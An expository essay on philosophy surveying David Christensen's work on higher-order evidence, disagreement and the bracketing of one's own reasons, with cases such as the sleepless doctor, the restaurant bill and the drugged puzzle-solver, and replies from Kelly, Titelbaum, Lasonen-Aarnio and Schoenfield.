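# David Christensen on Higher-Order Evidence and the Bracketing of One's Own Reasons

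## What counts as higher-order evidence: the sleepless doctor and the restaurant bill

In epistemology, the study of knowledge and rational belief, higher-order evidence is information that bears on a claim by indicating how well the thinker is likely to have reasoned about it. For example, a doctor may learn that she is exhausted, or a historian may learn that an equally able colleague has read the same documents and come to the opposite view. Neither has found a new symptom or a new document, but both seem to have a reason to be less sure. David Christensen, a philosopher at Brown University, asked what kind of reason that is in *Higher-Order Evidence* (2010). He has worked on the question ever since, and Brown University's page *David Christensen* lists a book on it, *Judging One's Own Case*, for 2026.

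In Christensen's first case, a medical resident diagnoses a patient and prescribes a treatment. A nurse then tells him that he has been awake for 36 hours. He knows that people who haven't slept are prone to mistakes, and perhaps also that his own record in that state is poor. He therefore lowers his confidence in the diagnosis and the prescription until he can carefully recheck his reasoning.

Philosophers usually measure confidence as a credence, a number from 0 (certain that the claim is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). The resident's credence in his diagnosis might fall from 0.95 to 0.7. The symptoms and test results are his first-order evidence, because they bear directly on what is wrong with the patient. His 36 hours without sleep are higher-order evidence. His tiredness doesn't make any illness more likely, and the symptoms are the same as they were before the nurse spoke.

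Suppose he took the nurse's news seriously and still kept his credence at 0.95. He would then hold a belief that he himself regards as probably irrational. Philosophers call this epistemic akrasia, after the Greek word for acting against one's own better judgement. Christensen, in *Epistemic Akrasia*, describes a resident named Anya in this state. She has been awake for 30 hours, she has a long history of miscalculating doses when tired, and she stays highly confident of the dose she has worked out while granting that her confidence is probably irrational. He thinks she should lose confidence even if the patient's chart does in fact support the dose. (In the same article he defends akratic beliefs in some stranger situations.)

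The resident's case relies on a distinction between two ways of being fallible. People may have too little evidence, so that even faultless reasoning leads them to a false belief, or they may have enough evidence and misjudge what it supports. Christensen illustrates the difference with the weather. An updated forecast gives someone a reason to lower her credence in sun tomorrow without casting doubt on how she reasoned from the old forecast. If she learns that she has systematically overestimated the chance of sun, she also has a reason to lower her credence, but she has learned something about herself rather than about the weather. Most theories of evidence had dealt with people who lack information. Daniel Whiting's *Recent Work on Higher-Order Evidence* describes the debate over higher-order evidence as largely about what to do with the risk of misjudging the information one has.

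### The restaurant bill

Disagreement can also be a sign of misjudgement, and it was the first such case that philosophers debated. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines five people splitting a restaurant bill. They can all see the total and have agreed to tip 20 per cent and pay equal shares. Two friends in the group work out the shares in their heads. One becomes highly confident that each person owes $43, and the other becomes highly confident that the answer is $45. The two have divided bills this way for years. They nearly always agree, and when they have disagreed, each has been right as often as the other. Tonight neither is especially tired or has had more wine or coffee than the other, and neither felt more or less sure of the sum than usual. Christensen concludes that the first friend should lower her credence in $43 and raise her credence in $45 until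 the two are roughly equal.

Being good at sums does not protect the first diner from this drop in confidence. Suppose, for illustration, that each diner errs 2 per cent of the time, that their errors are independent, and that two wrong answers never coincide. Before her friend speaks, the first diner's credence in $43 should be 0.98. The two will disagree if exactly one of them errs (probability 2 × 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0392) or if both do (0.0004), for a total of 0.0396. The probability that she is right and her friend is wrong is half of 0.0392, or 0.0196. Given that they disagree, her credence in $43 should therefore be 0.0196 / 0.0396, or about 0.495. Her credence in $45 should be the same, and the remaining 0.01 goes to neither being right. If both diners improved equally at sums, they would disagree less often, but their answers would still be equally likely to be right when they did.

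This calculation uses only the diners' track records. It leaves out the first diner's own working, which may be correct. The dispute is over whether she should leave it out. In *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005), Thomas Kelly argued that people need not revise their views merely because an equal disagrees. Suppose two people share the same evidence, and one of them has read it correctly. After they compare notes, she has that evidence plus two opposed opinions of equal weight. The opinions cancel out, so the original evidence still favours her view. She need not think she is the better judge in general, only that she judged better this time, just as one of two equally strong chess players may win a particular game.

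Kelly had in mind questions that people have studied at length, such as why Harry Truman decided to drop the atomic bomb, and his thesis covers only people who have already scrutinised the evidence thoroughly. Quickly working out a restaurant bill arguably falls outside it. If his reasoning did apply there, though, the diner who happened to be right could stay confident, while her friend, who feels just as sure and has just as good a track record, would have to give way. That is hard to accept for mental arithmetic but less obviously wrong for history or philosophy, where nobody keeps a record of past successes.

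Evidence can call for a large loss of confidence without being higher-order. Christensen shows this with two equally skilled scientists who test the same new drug on different groups of patients of equal size. One becomes highly confident that the drug works somewhat better than the standard therapy, then learns, to her surprise, that her colleague is highly confident that it works somewhat worse. She should become much less confident, perhaps by as much as the diner, and nobody is tempted to say that she should stand firm. But she has little reason to think that either of them reasoned badly. From her colleague's opinion she learns about the results for a second group of patients, which are ordinary first-order evidence. The two diners, by contrast, were looking at the same bill, so at least one of them must have made a mistake.

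Even in the restaurant case, one item of evidence can bear on a belief in two ways. The friend's answer is ordinary testimony that the share is $45, and it is also a sign that the first diner may have miscalculated. Christensen later came to think it a mistake to sort items of evidence into two kinds. In *Formulating Independence* (2019), he adds that the friend is bad at sums involving sevens and that the bill contains three of them. The figures on the bill then support an answer directly and also bear on which diner is more likely to have made a mistake.

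The term "higher-order evidence" came out of this debate over disagreement. Kelly introduced it in his 2005 essay, and Richard Feldman wrote of "second-order evidence" in *Respecting the Evidence* the same year. In 2007 Christensen published the restaurant case and Adam Elga published *Reflection and Disagreement*. Both held that a person should estimate which side has erred without relying on her own reasoning about the disputed question. The worry is much older, and Whiting finds it in ancient scepticism and in Descartes, who rejected all the proofs he had once accepted because people make mistakes even in simple geometry.

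Philosophers still do not agree on a definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* acknowledges, and Christensen has changed his own. In 2010 he described cases in which people learn that their earlier beliefs were "rationally sub-par". By *Disagreement, Drugs, etc.* (2016) he was writing about evidence concerning the reliability of one's thinking, and in *Formulating Independence* he defined the term that way. He explains the change in *Disagreement*, an interview with Richard Marshall, using the example of two meteorologists with the same training and data. The first forecasts rain and the second forecasts no rain. An infallible oracle, who knows everything about rational belief and nothing about the weather, assures them that both forecasts were perfectly rational, because the data allow more than one rational opinion. In their past disagreements, the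 second has been right at least as often as the first. The first forecaster no longer has reason to doubt her rationality, but she should still be less confident of rain because the disagreement casts doubt on her accuracy.

With the new definition, Christensen also no longer needs an assumption he worked with in 2007, that a given body of evidence allows only one maximally rational response. On that assumption, two people who disagree about shared evidence cannot both have responded perfectly. Many philosophers reject the assumption, and Christensen now regards its truth as a separate question.

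### Whether it is evidence at all

There is something odd about counting a doctor's lack of sleep as evidence about his patient, even though plenty of ordinary evidence is indirect. In one of Christensen's examples, a witness sees a yellow Hummer near the scene of a murder, which is evidence against a man named Jocko only because the police also believe that Jocko drives one. That belief links the sighting to Jocko. The doctor's alertness doesn't link the symptoms to a treatment in this way, because they point to that treatment whether or not he has slept.

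Christensen retells a further puzzle of Kelly's using two people, Alice and Ben, who share a body of evidence, E, that bears on some claim P. Alice comes to believe P on the basis of E and tells Ben, who is still undecided. Should Ben now count both E and the fact that Alice believes P as evidence for P? Alice herself does not. If asked for her reasons, she would cite E, and it would be absurd for her to add that she believes P. Ben has all the evidence she used, so it is hard to see how her belief could be an extra reason for him. Kelly suspected that counting it would be double-counting. He compared the case to an insurer who charges a teenager more because teenagers as a group drive recklessly. If the insurer could see how this teenager drives, age would stop mattering. But Kelly did not think the argument decisive.

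Christensen replies that the force of higher-order evidence often depends on who the thinker is. If Ben is leaning towards not-P, Alice's opinion should make him wonder whether he has misread E, and should move him some way towards P. Alice gains nothing from her own opinion, because it can't serve as a check on the thinking that produced it. The comparison with the insurer fails because an insurer who watches the teenager drive sees directly what age was a stand-in for, whereas Ben, even with E in front of him, still has to judge what E supports and can get that wrong.

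What a fact supports may vary with a person's other beliefs, but it does not normally vary with who she is. Yet a well-rested colleague could read the same chart as the resident, know that he has been awake for 36 hours, and have no reason to doubt her own diagnosis. Christensen's sharper example is a friend who knows that someone has drugged the puzzle-solver beside her. One could restore the usual picture by counting claims such as "I am Alice" as part of a person's evidence. Christensen does not object, but he remarks that the reason for adding such claims would be that the thinker's identity matters, so adding them concedes his point.

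Hartry Field had proposed a principled way to exclude this sort of information from the evidence. In *Apriority as an Evaluative Notion* (2000), he argued that experience cannot undermine a priori justification, the kind of support that beliefs in logic and mathematics seem to have independently of experience. A case in which famous logicians reject a theorem that someone has just proved seems to be a counterexample. Field responded by counting as evidence only what affects a claim's "ideal credibility", its credibility when we ignore everyone's computational limits. Ideally, a logical truth is fully credible whatever the logicians think, so their dissent is not evidence against it. Field did not deny that real people should lose confidence when experts contradict them about complicated logic.

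Christensen points out that the exclusion would apply widely. The diner's answer of $43 rests on arithmetic, so her friend's answer of $45 would no longer count. There is also no obvious line between failing to see what follows logically from the evidence and failing to see what the evidence makes probable. Without such a line, the resident's 36 hours without sleep would not count either.

Christensen's main reply is to imagine a flawless reasoner, who sees perfectly what every body of evidence entails and what it makes probable. She then receives strong evidence that someone has given her a drug that makes false claims look clearly true. The evidence is misleading, since nothing is wrong with her. But misleading evidence often leads rational people away from the truth, as when a witness with a spotless record lies, and Christensen does not see how being flawless would entitle her to ignore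 it. If she can't ignore it, even a perfect reasoner's rational credence in a logical truth can fall below its ideal credibility. In a later proposal, from 2005, Field dropped ideal credibility and required that evidence against an a priori claim be "direct", meaning that it does not depend on the reliability of the people who believe or disbelieve the claim. Christensen thinks this just writes the exclusion of higher-order evidence into the definition. He does think Field's view has some merit, because the flawless reasoner becomes worse off in one respect when she lowers her credence in a truth she sees perfectly.

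In *Christensen on ideal rationality*, a 2023 blog post, Wolfgang Schwarz doubts that an ideally rational agent should lower her confidence in a complex logical truth she has accepted when she learns that a drug may have impaired her reasoning. Every body of evidence entails every logical truth. So whatever she learns about drugs, her evidence still entails the claim, and therefore entails that her reasoning reached the right answer. Schwarz questions how such evidence could give her reason to doubt it. He thinks an ideally rational agent has credences that obey the laws of probability, which give every logical truth a credence of 1. Her certainty comes from the coherence of her credences, not from a proof, so learning that her reasoning is faulty does not affect it. She could even test her reasoning by doing proofs in her head and comparing the results with what she already knows. Schwarz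 is inclined to agree with Christensen about ordinary people, who cannot see everything that their evidence entails.

How seriously this objection damages Christensen's view depends on what ideal rationality requires. If it requires obeying the laws of probability no matter what else is at stake, then Schwarz is right about logical truths, and Christensen needs a different example for his flawless reasoner. A medical diagnosis might work, because the laws of probability leave most credences about patients and illnesses open. They do not by themselves require a flawless diagnostician to ignore the news that someone has drugged her. Christensen could also reject the assumption that ideal rationality always requires obeying these laws. He treats respect for logic as one rational ideal among several, and he does not see how anyone could be ideally rational in trusting a conclusion while thinking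 that the reasoning behind it was probably unreliable.

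## Why one's own reasons must be set aside: the drugged puzzle-solver

Christensen's main argument uses a simple logic puzzle. A volunteer joins an experiment on a drug that badly impairs people's ability to solve such puzzles. The 80 per cent of people who are susceptible to the drug still understand the puzzles clearly and feel quite normal after taking it, but they almost always reach the wrong answer. The volunteer watches videos of them expressing extreme confidence in absurd conclusions. He sips a coffee while he reads the consent form, and before giving him any pills, the experimenters set him a practice question. All bulls are fierce, and Ferdinand is not a fierce bull. Must it be true that Ferdinand is fierce, that he is not fierce, that he is a bull, or that he is not a bull?

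Only the last must be true. If Ferdinand were a bull, he would be fierce, and so a fierce bull, which he is not. He may still be fierce, since he could be a fierce dog. The volunteer works this out and becomes extremely confident of his answer. The experimenters then tell him that the drug was in his coffee.

Christensen thinks the volunteer should now become much less confident, even if he is one of the 20 per cent who are immune. He asks anyone who doubts this whether it would be reasonable for the volunteer to bet heavily on his answer. He also asks whether, if the volunteer had been working out a dose for a critically ill patient, it would be morally acceptable to write the prescription without asking someone else to check it. If a check becomes obligatory only after the news about the coffee, the likely reason is that the doctor can no longer be so sure of her calculation. A general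 duty to get a second opinion whenever a life is at stake, however confident the doctor is, would not explain the change, because the stakes were just as high before the news.

The volunteer has no reason to doubt the facts about bulls and Ferdinand, which the puzzle stipulates. Those facts entail his answer, and no further information can change that. If he is immune to the drug, he has also seen the entailment correctly and believes the answer because of it. His total evidence therefore seems to support the answer as strongly as it did before, yet he should be less confident. Christensen concludes that he must, at least to some extent, "put aside or bracket" his original reasons, giving them less weight than they are due even though nobody has refuted them.

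To simplify the case, suppose that immune people always answer correctly and susceptible people never do. The volunteer's answer is then right if and only if he is immune, so he must have the same credence in both. If he keeps a credence of 0.99 in his answer, he must also be 0.99 confident that he is immune, although only one person in five is. To raise his odds of being immune from 1:4 to 99:1, he would need evidence that is 396 times as likely if he is immune as if he is susceptible. His feeling of certainty can't be that evidence, since susceptible people feel just as certain. Christensen imagines some of the people in the videos hotly insisting that they must be immune, because they can just see that their answers are correct.

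The correctness of the volunteer's answer would be strong enough evidence that he is immune, because a susceptible person would almost never have reached it. But he knows it is correct only through reasoning that the drug may have spoiled. Arguing from his answer to his immunity therefore begs the question, although the argument is not circular in either of the usual senses. A classically circular argument has a premise whose plausibility depends on the conclusion. The volunteer's premises are the terms of the puzzle, the answer he reached and the way the drug works, and none of them presupposes that he is immune. A rule-circular argument uses a rule of inference that is reliable only if the conclusion is true, as an inductive argument for induction does. The volunteer uses ordinary logic, which is reliable whether or not he is immune.

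A ban on these two kinds of circularity would therefore not rule out the volunteer's argument, and Christensen infers that higher-order evidence calls for some further restriction. He proposes an independence principle, which requires people to judge their reliability without relying on the reasoning in doubt. The case for bracketing does not need so strong a principle, because even a small loss of confidence means that the volunteer has given his reasons less than their full weight. Christensen has met people who find it obvious that the volunteer should be no more than 20 per cent confident, others who are equally sure that he should stay fully confident, and others who favour something in between. Christensen's argument conflicts only with the view that the volunteer should stay fully confident.

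### The juror and the suspect's twin

The point is especially clear in logic, because a valid proof leaves no doubt about what follows. But Christensen thinks that bracketing also applies to reasoning that makes a conclusion merely probable. He imagines a juror in the trial of Jocko, the murder suspect with the yellow Hummer. The evidence covers Jocko's whereabouts, habits and motives, and includes clear video footage in which he appears to brag about the killing. The juror uses inference to the best explanation, believing the hypothesis that would best explain the evidence, and becomes extremely confident that he did it. She then gets strong evidence that someone drugged her that morning with something that distorts how people judge explanations. She should become much less confident, even though Jocko's guilt still explains the footage and the other evidence extremely well, whether or not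 she was drugged.

Suppose instead that she learns that Jocko changed his appearance before the murder, and that he has an identical twin who shares every characteristic that seemed to tie Jocko to the crime. She should again become much less confident, but this time she does not need to bracket any of her reasons. She can still rely fully on inference to the best explanation, which no longer favours Jocko now that she knows about the twin.

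Evidence that one has been drugged resembles what John Pollock called an undercutting defeater, information that breaks the link between evidence and a conclusion without showing that the conclusion is false. In the standard example, a wall looks red, and then the observer learns that a red lamp is shining on it. It would be natural to treat the evidence about the drug as an undercutting defeater too, and philosophers who think it is something else disagree about how it differs.

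Richard Feldman suggested that the red lamp leaves the general connection between looking red and being red intact and shows only that it can't be relied on here, whereas higher-order evidence suggests that there was never any connection between the evidence and the conclusion. Christensen thinks there is something right about this, but he offers a counterexample. Suppose the police learn that a lender repossessed Jocko's Hummer a month before the murder, and that he now drives a used beige Hyundai. This is ordinary undercutting, yet it leaves no general connection between sightings of yellow Hummers at crime scenes and Jocko's guilt. Christensen therefore locates the difference between ordinary undercutting and higher-order evidence in bracketing itself.

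Maria Lasonen-Aarnio (2013), in *Higher-order evidence and the limits of defeat*, points to a difference in what people learn about their past beliefs. Someone who hears about the red lamp can still think that, until then, it was reasonable to believe the wall was red, whereas the volunteer has to suspect that his belief was never rational.

Joshua DiPaolo (2016), in *Higher-Order Defeat Is Object-Independent*, adds a contrast that does not rely on any theory of evidence. News of the red lamp gives someone reason for second thoughts if they think the wall is red, but not if they think it isn't. News of the drug would call for second thoughts whichever answer the volunteer had picked. DiPaolo also describes a Republican and a Democrat who each think it moderately likely that their own party will win the next presidential election. Both then learn that they tend to underrate the chances of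 political outcomes they want. The Republican should become more confident of a Republican victory, and the Democrat of a Democratic one.

DiPaolo tentatively concludes from this that higher-order evidence works by giving people a reason not to be in a certain state of belief, whatever that belief is about, and not by changing how well the evidence supports a claim. This would explain how the volunteer's evidence can still support his answer while his confidence in it becomes irrational.

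### Sunday's forecast of Monday's belief

Another of Christensen's comparisons concerns how beliefs should change over time. On Sunday, a scientist is waiting for results that she will see on Monday. One possible result, E, would be very surprising, and a hypothesis H would explain it extremely well. She is not confident of H on Sunday, but she is highly confident that H is true if she is going to learn E. If she does learn E on Monday, she should become highly confident of H, in line with her conditional opinion on Sunday.

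Now suppose that on Monday she learns both E and D, where D is the news that her breakfast coffee contained a drug that disrupts judgements of explanation. On Sunday she should think that H is very likely if she is going to learn E and D, because the drug has no bearing on how well H explains E. But when she learns them, she should not become highly confident of H, because she can't then trust her judgement of what explains what. She can see on Sunday that, if she learns both, she will have to withhold high confidence from a hypothesis that is very probably true.

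A faulty instrument has no such effect. Suppose E is a set of instrument readings, and on Monday she also learns that an electrical surge at breakfast threw the instrument out of calibration. She should not then be confident of H. But if asked on Sunday how likely H was given those readings from a miscalibrated instrument, she would already have said that they didn't justify confidence in H.

Christensen adds that the drug also distorts people's memories of their earlier credences, so that on Monday the scientist cannot get round it by relying on her memory of what she thought on Sunday, when her head was clear. Evidence that the drug may have affected her memory and judgement is enough to stop her relying on either, even if it actually affected neither.

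Christensen originally took this case to refute conditionalization, the standard rule for updating in Bayesian theories, which treat rational beliefs as probabilities. Under that rule, a person's new credence in a claim should equal her old credence in it on the supposition of what she has just learned. Juan Comesaña and Joel Pust pointed out that the drug undermines the scientist's confidence only because she knows that it is now Monday morning, which she did not believe on Sunday. So E and D are not all that she has learned, and the rule does not strictly require her credence on Monday to match her Sunday credence on the supposition of E and D. Christensen accepts this but still sees a contrast with the faulty instrument, because she learns that it is Monday in that case too, and it makes no important difference there.

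In *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat*, Miriam Schoenfield (2025) argues that the concession does not remove the deeper conflict with Bayesian theory. One of the main arguments for conditionalization is that a person should expect, given her earlier credences, that this plan will make her beliefs most accurate. On Sunday, the plan she should expect to be most accurate is to ignore the drug and believe H if E turns up. Lowering her confidence goes against that plan, even if some version of conditionalization can be made to allow it.

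Bayesian theories have no trouble with doubts about eyesight, and Schoenfield explains why. They can treat colour vision as an instrument that gives a reading. Suppose that a person starts with credence *p* that a wall is red, and that her eyes give the right verdict with probability *r*, whatever the colour of the wall. Once it looks red to her, her credence should be

*pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)).

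If *p* is 0.5 and *r* is 0.9, the result is 0.9. If she then learns that her colour vision is no better than chance, *r* falls to 0.5 and the formula reduces to *p*, so she goes back to 0.5.

Treating reasoning in the same way causes a problem. In Schoenfield's example, a pilot works out from her gauges that she has enough fuel, then hears that a lack of oxygen has probably reduced her reasoning to guesswork. Before she started, her credence that she had enough fuel was 0.5. To return to 0.5 by the same route, she must also start with a credence of 0.5 that the readings support "enough fuel" rather than "not enough", raise it when she finds herself judging that they do, and lower it again when she hears about the oxygen. But if that starting point is rational, her credence in having enough fuel, given the readings alone, should also be 0.5. The readings would then support neither answer.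 A pilot who understood this could no longer judge that they support "enough fuel", and the account relied on that judgement. Schoenfield attributes the problem to demanding too much of the notion of rationality, which has to supply both what the instrument measures and the rules for using it.

Schoenfield's own sketch avoids this by distinguishing what a person is disposed to say at once from what she would say after careful reflection. At first the pilot has no immediate view about the fuel and treats the results of her reflection as expert advice. When she hears about the oxygen, she stops doing so and returns to having no view. She is never uncertain about what rationality requires. The model makes good sense of what ordinary people do when they doubt their own thinking. But Schoenfield does not offer it as a theory of ideally rational agents, and Christensen thinks that even a flawless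 reasoner must respond to evidence that she has taken such a drug.

### Ways of resisting the verdict

Someone could avoid bracketing by denying that the entailment was ever the volunteer's reason. On a highly subjective view, his reason was only that the answer *seemed* to follow. Learning about the coffee then undercuts that reason, just as learning that a red lamp is shining on a wall undercuts the wall's appearance as a reason to think it is red. Christensen objects that this view makes rational belief far too easy. Someone might reason that if it is raining the street is wet, that it is not raining, and that the street is therefore not wet. This argument is invalid, and his belief is not rational just because he finds the argument conclusive. Nor is a scientist's belief in her pet theory rational just because her attachment to the theory makes it seem to her to explain the data best.

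A more moderate view identifies the volunteer's reason with his insight into the entailment. Christensen grants that on some versions of this view the drug would look more like ordinary undercutting. But unless doubt is enough to destroy the insight, an immune volunteer still has it after he hears about the coffee, so he still has something to set aside.

Michael Titelbaum (2015), in *Rationality's Fixed Point*, defends the opposite verdict, that anyone who judged the evidence correctly must keep the belief. He starts from the widely accepted premise that akrasia is irrational. Suppose a situation requires a belief but also permits a person to think that belief forbidden. If she thinks it forbidden and holds it anyway, she is akratic. If she doesn't hold it, she lacks a belief that her situation requires. Either way she is irrational, so the situation cannot permit her to think the belief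 forbidden. Titelbaum generalises this into the thesis that mistakes about what rationality requires are irrational, however good the evidence for them may seem.

He applies the thesis to a man who solves an arithmetic problem correctly and then hears from a thousand acknowledged experts that he is wrong. If he gave way, he would come to believe, falsely, that his original evidence required a different answer. He must therefore stand firm. Titelbaum admits that this "feels preposterous", and he says that his reply also covers people who learn that a lack of oxygen may have impaired their reasoning. He thinks that the ban on akrasia belongs to the very idea of rationality, whereas the urge to defer to the experts comes from overgeneralising the trust that testimony normally deserves. To the complaint that the man can't tell whether he is the one who got it right, he replies that the entailment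 is as open to view as it was before the experts spoke. (He also leaves room for the possibility that in such cases no response is free of rational flaws.)

The short argument about akrasia concerns beliefs about what a person's *present* situation requires, so it does not by itself settle the volunteer's case. His present situation includes the news about the coffee, and he can consistently be unsure of his answer and think that he should now be unsure of it. To show that he is making a mistake, Titelbaum has to extend the thesis to beliefs about what the puzzle required on its own. He suggests that the most obvious way to do this is to hold that everyone has a justification for the truths about rational requirements that no empirical evidence can outweigh. Anyone who thinks that the drug should shake the volunteer's confidence will probably reject that, because evidence of having taken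 such a drug seems like the kind that could outweigh it. Mattias Skipper, in *Reconciling Enkrasia and Higher-Order Defeat*, also argues that people can reject akrasia and still let higher-order evidence defeat their beliefs. He distinguishes two versions of Titelbaum's argument and finds neither sound, one of them because it misconstrues the ban on akrasia. Christensen would not grant the argument's starting point, since in *Epistemic Akrasia* he denies that akrasia is irrational in itself.

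Lasonen-Aarnio accepts akrasia in cases like the volunteer's. On her view, a belief can be fully rational even though the believer has what looks like strong evidence that it is not. An immune volunteer may keep his answer while believing that he probably should not, because even if someone should *believe* that she ought to give up a belief, it does not follow that she ought to give it up. She reaches this view by elimination, arguing that every attempt to let higher-order evidence defeat beliefs in all cases leads to paradox or unmanageable complexity. Earl Conee, in *Higher-Order Defeat and Withholding Judgment*, replies that some theories of such defeat escape her main argument, though he grants that two further problems she raises also threaten those theories.

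Lasonen-Aarnio can also explain why the volunteer's confidence looks so bad. She agrees that people who ignore evidence of their own impairment are unreasonable, because they show habits of mind that are bad for gaining knowledge, but she denies that their beliefs must therefore be irrational. Her disagreement with Christensen is partly about what to call the fault and partly about whether the belief itself can still be fully rational.

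Sophie Horowitz objects that if this combination is rational once, it should be rational many times. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents her argument, a person in this position could use her own beliefs to build up an impressive record of success. Suppose the volunteer solves twenty puzzles after drinking the coffee. Each time he keeps his answer, notes that it is the answer he gave, and counts himself right. After twenty apparent successes, he concludes that the drug never affected him. That conclusion is absurd, because he has checked his answers only against his own reasoning.

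In the simplified version of the case, the volunteer's answer to the first puzzle is right if and only if he is immune. If he keeps a credence of 0.99 in the answer but only 0.2 in his immunity, his credences violate the laws of probability. If he raises his credence in his immunity to match, he no longer doubts his own reasoning, so he no longer has the combination of confidence and self-doubt that Lasonen-Aarnio defends.

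Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen has proposed a milder version of her view, on which people who get higher-order evidence may keep their credence but should hold it less firmly, so that they change it more readily when new evidence comes in. Max Forster (2026), in *Conditionalization, Doxastic Resilience, and Higher-Order Defeat*, argues that this leads to "normative over-determination" if Bayesian rules already govern how people update their first-order credences. The proposal also does badly on Christensen's tests, because a volunteer who holds a credence of 0.99 less firmly still has that credence when someone offers him a bet or he has to decide whether to write the prescription.

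## How the independence principle is stated: the drugged logician and the blood test

The drugged volunteer must set aside reasons that may be good, but his case doesn't settle which reasons these are or what should guide him instead. Christensen and Elga had given strong answers in 2007, though only for disagreements. Christensen's diner had to move towards her friend's answer if a mistake by her would explain the disagreement just as well as a mistake by her friend. Elga put a similar idea in terms of probability. A person's confidence that she is the one who is right should equal the probability she would have given to this before she thought about the question, supposing that a disagreement of just this sort would arise.

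In *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* (2011), Christensen states the principle that when a person decides how much weight to give someone else's opinion about a claim, she should not rely on the reasoning behind her own initial opinion. Otherwise, a layman could dismiss any number of experts by saying that since his view is true, they must all be wrong this time.

Kelly objected that principles like this make rational belief too easy to achieve. Suppose two equally reliable people share evidence that supports a credence of only 0.2 in some claim. Both misread it, and one arrives at 0.7 and the other at 0.9. If they set their own reasoning aside and split the difference, they end up at 0.8, which is hardly a rational response to the evidence they started with. Christensen agrees that it isn't. He replies that they have responded correctly to one piece of evidence,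 each other's opinion, and that this can't repair the mistakes they had already made. The original evidence still gives both of them a reason to come down to 0.2. (He also denies that equals should always split the difference. Someone at 0.92 who learns that an equally reliable friend has reached 0.91 may have reason to go *above* 0.92, because the friend's result suggests that she made no mistake.)

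Another of Kelly's examples is harder to answer. One person correctly arrives at a credence of 0.2, her equally reliable friend arrives at 0.8, and they compromise at 0.5. They now seem to have the same evidence and the same credence, so it is hard to see how one could be rational and the other not. Christensen relies on his point that a person's own opinion can't serve as a check on the thinking that produced it. She has the original evidence, which supports 0.2, and the contrary opinion of someone she has reason to trust, so 0.5 is roughly right for her. Her friend has the original evidence and *her* opinion, which both support 0.2, so he has no good reason to stop at 0.5. Christensen adds that an onlooker who knew everything the two of them knew should end up below 0.5.

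Kelly later argued that no independence principle is needed, because people need only respect their total evidence. Once an expert disagrees with someone, that person's total evidence no longer supports her belief, so she can't use the belief to dismiss the expert. He also pointed out that people should be less than certain of a hard calculation even before anyone disagrees with them, which a principle about other people's opinions can't explain. In *On Acting as Judge in One's Own (Epistemic) Case*, Christensen (2018) takes this as a reason to widen the principle to every kind of doubt about one's own thinking.

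He also argues that respect for total evidence does not explain enough by itself. In a multiple-choice test with randomly placed answers, a student has a credence of 0.2 that option C, "15", is correct. She then sees that the question is 2.5 × (9 − 3) and becomes almost certain that C is correct. In another test she gets 15 for the same sum, then learns that she has taken a drug that makes people get such sums wrong four times out of five. Her credence should fall to about 0.2. In both tests she has a statistic that supports a credence of 0.2 and a sum that entails 15. The sum overrides the statistic about the options but not the statistic about the drug, and an independence principle would explain why.

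### Alicia's birthdays

Christensen made his most detailed attempt to state the principle in *Formulating Independence*. He begins with a woman named Alicia, who learns two things from a source she rightly trusts:

- A: Karla was born in May if and only if Kayla was not.
- B: Either Kayla was born in May, or the twins Layla and Lola both were.

Alicia infers P, that if Karla was born in May, so was Layla. This follows because if Karla was born in May, A implies that Kayla was not. B then implies that both twins were born in May, and so Layla was. Alicia's credence in P is 0.99.

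Alicia then learns that, before she started thinking about the puzzle, someone slipped her a drug that disrupts reasoning about birthdays. When people on this drug become highly confident of a conclusion, they are wrong 30 per cent of the time, even though they feel clear-headed. Alicia has taken it before and has the same record. She would therefore be right in about 70 per cent of cases like this one, so her credence in P should fall to about 0.7. Like the volunteer, she can't use her answer to show that the drug has not affected her.

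Christensen calls 0.7 Alicia's *independent hypothetical credence*. It is the credence in P that would be rational for her, leaving out her reasoning from A and B, on the supposition that she took the drug and then became highly confident of P on the basis of A and B. She still takes into account that her reasoning led her to P, in effect treating herself as a measuring instrument and her high credence as its reading. If the drug caused mistakes only 2 per cent of the time, her independent hypothetical credence would be about 0.98. The hypothetical credence can also be higher than the original one. For example, a hiker whose credence in rain is 0.5 should become more confident of rain if she learns that she is too optimistic about the weather.

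In Christensen's first formulation, a person's final credence should "reflect" her independent hypothetical credence. He thinks the two should be equal, but he chose the looser word to leave room for views that give higher-order evidence less force.

It is unclear what leaving out her reasoning involves. If it meant leaving out the evidence she reasoned from, the diner whose friend is bad at sums with sevens would have to ignore the sevens on the bill, even though they give her a good reason to trust her own answer over her friend's.

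Another option is to leave out only the reasoning Alicia actually went through. She could then still use A and B to estimate her reliability. Because A and B entail P, she would conclude that she was almost certainly right, and the principle would have no effect. Han van Wietmarschen defended this narrow reading for quick disagreements, arguing that a friend's dissent gives one reason to doubt only the reasoning one has just done. Christensen replies that a pilot who knows she is probably short of oxygen has reason to distrust *any* calculation she might make from her gauges, including one she hasn't begun. His second formulation therefore leaves out the "first-order bearing" of the evidence on the claim, meaning all the direct support A and B give P, however anyone might work it out.

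### Using facts about one's own reasoning

The principle still lets people use facts about how they reasoned, as long as they don't assume the reasoning was sound. Suppose the diner works out the shares on paper, checks them several times with a calculator, and gets $43 every time. Her friend, who seems to have been just as careful, then says $45. The diner should stay confident. Jennifer Lackey and Ernest Sosa saw this kind of case as a problem for independence principles, since the diner's only reason for doubting her friend seems to be her own calculation.

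Christensen finds another reason. Two sober, sincere people who check a simple sum this carefully almost never get different answers, so something odd must have happened. One of them may be joking or drunk, or may have only pretended to check. The diner can rule out most of these possibilities for herself but not for her friend. She could have reasoned this way before seeing the bill, so she isn't relying on the answer being $43. In the original case, where each did the sum once in their head, an ordinary slip is by far the most likely explanation, and she can't rule that out for herself.

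Andrew Moon offered a different counterexample. Boris knows that Cho is a reliable source. Cho tells him that Peggy is at the party, and that if she is there, Quinn is unreliable about her whereabouts. Boris then meets Quinn, about whom he knows nothing else, and Quinn says that Peggy is not at the party. Boris dismisses this, and Moon thinks he is right to. But Boris seems to be relying on his belief that Peggy is there, which Quinn disputes. Moon proposed adding exceptions to the principle for such cases.

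Christensen doubts that it needs them. Boris can set aside the question of where Peggy is and consider only the pattern of his evidence. A reliable source made a claim, and an unknown source denied it. The reliable source had also said that the unknown one was unreliable in cases where the claim was true. Beliefs formed in situations like this are usually correct.

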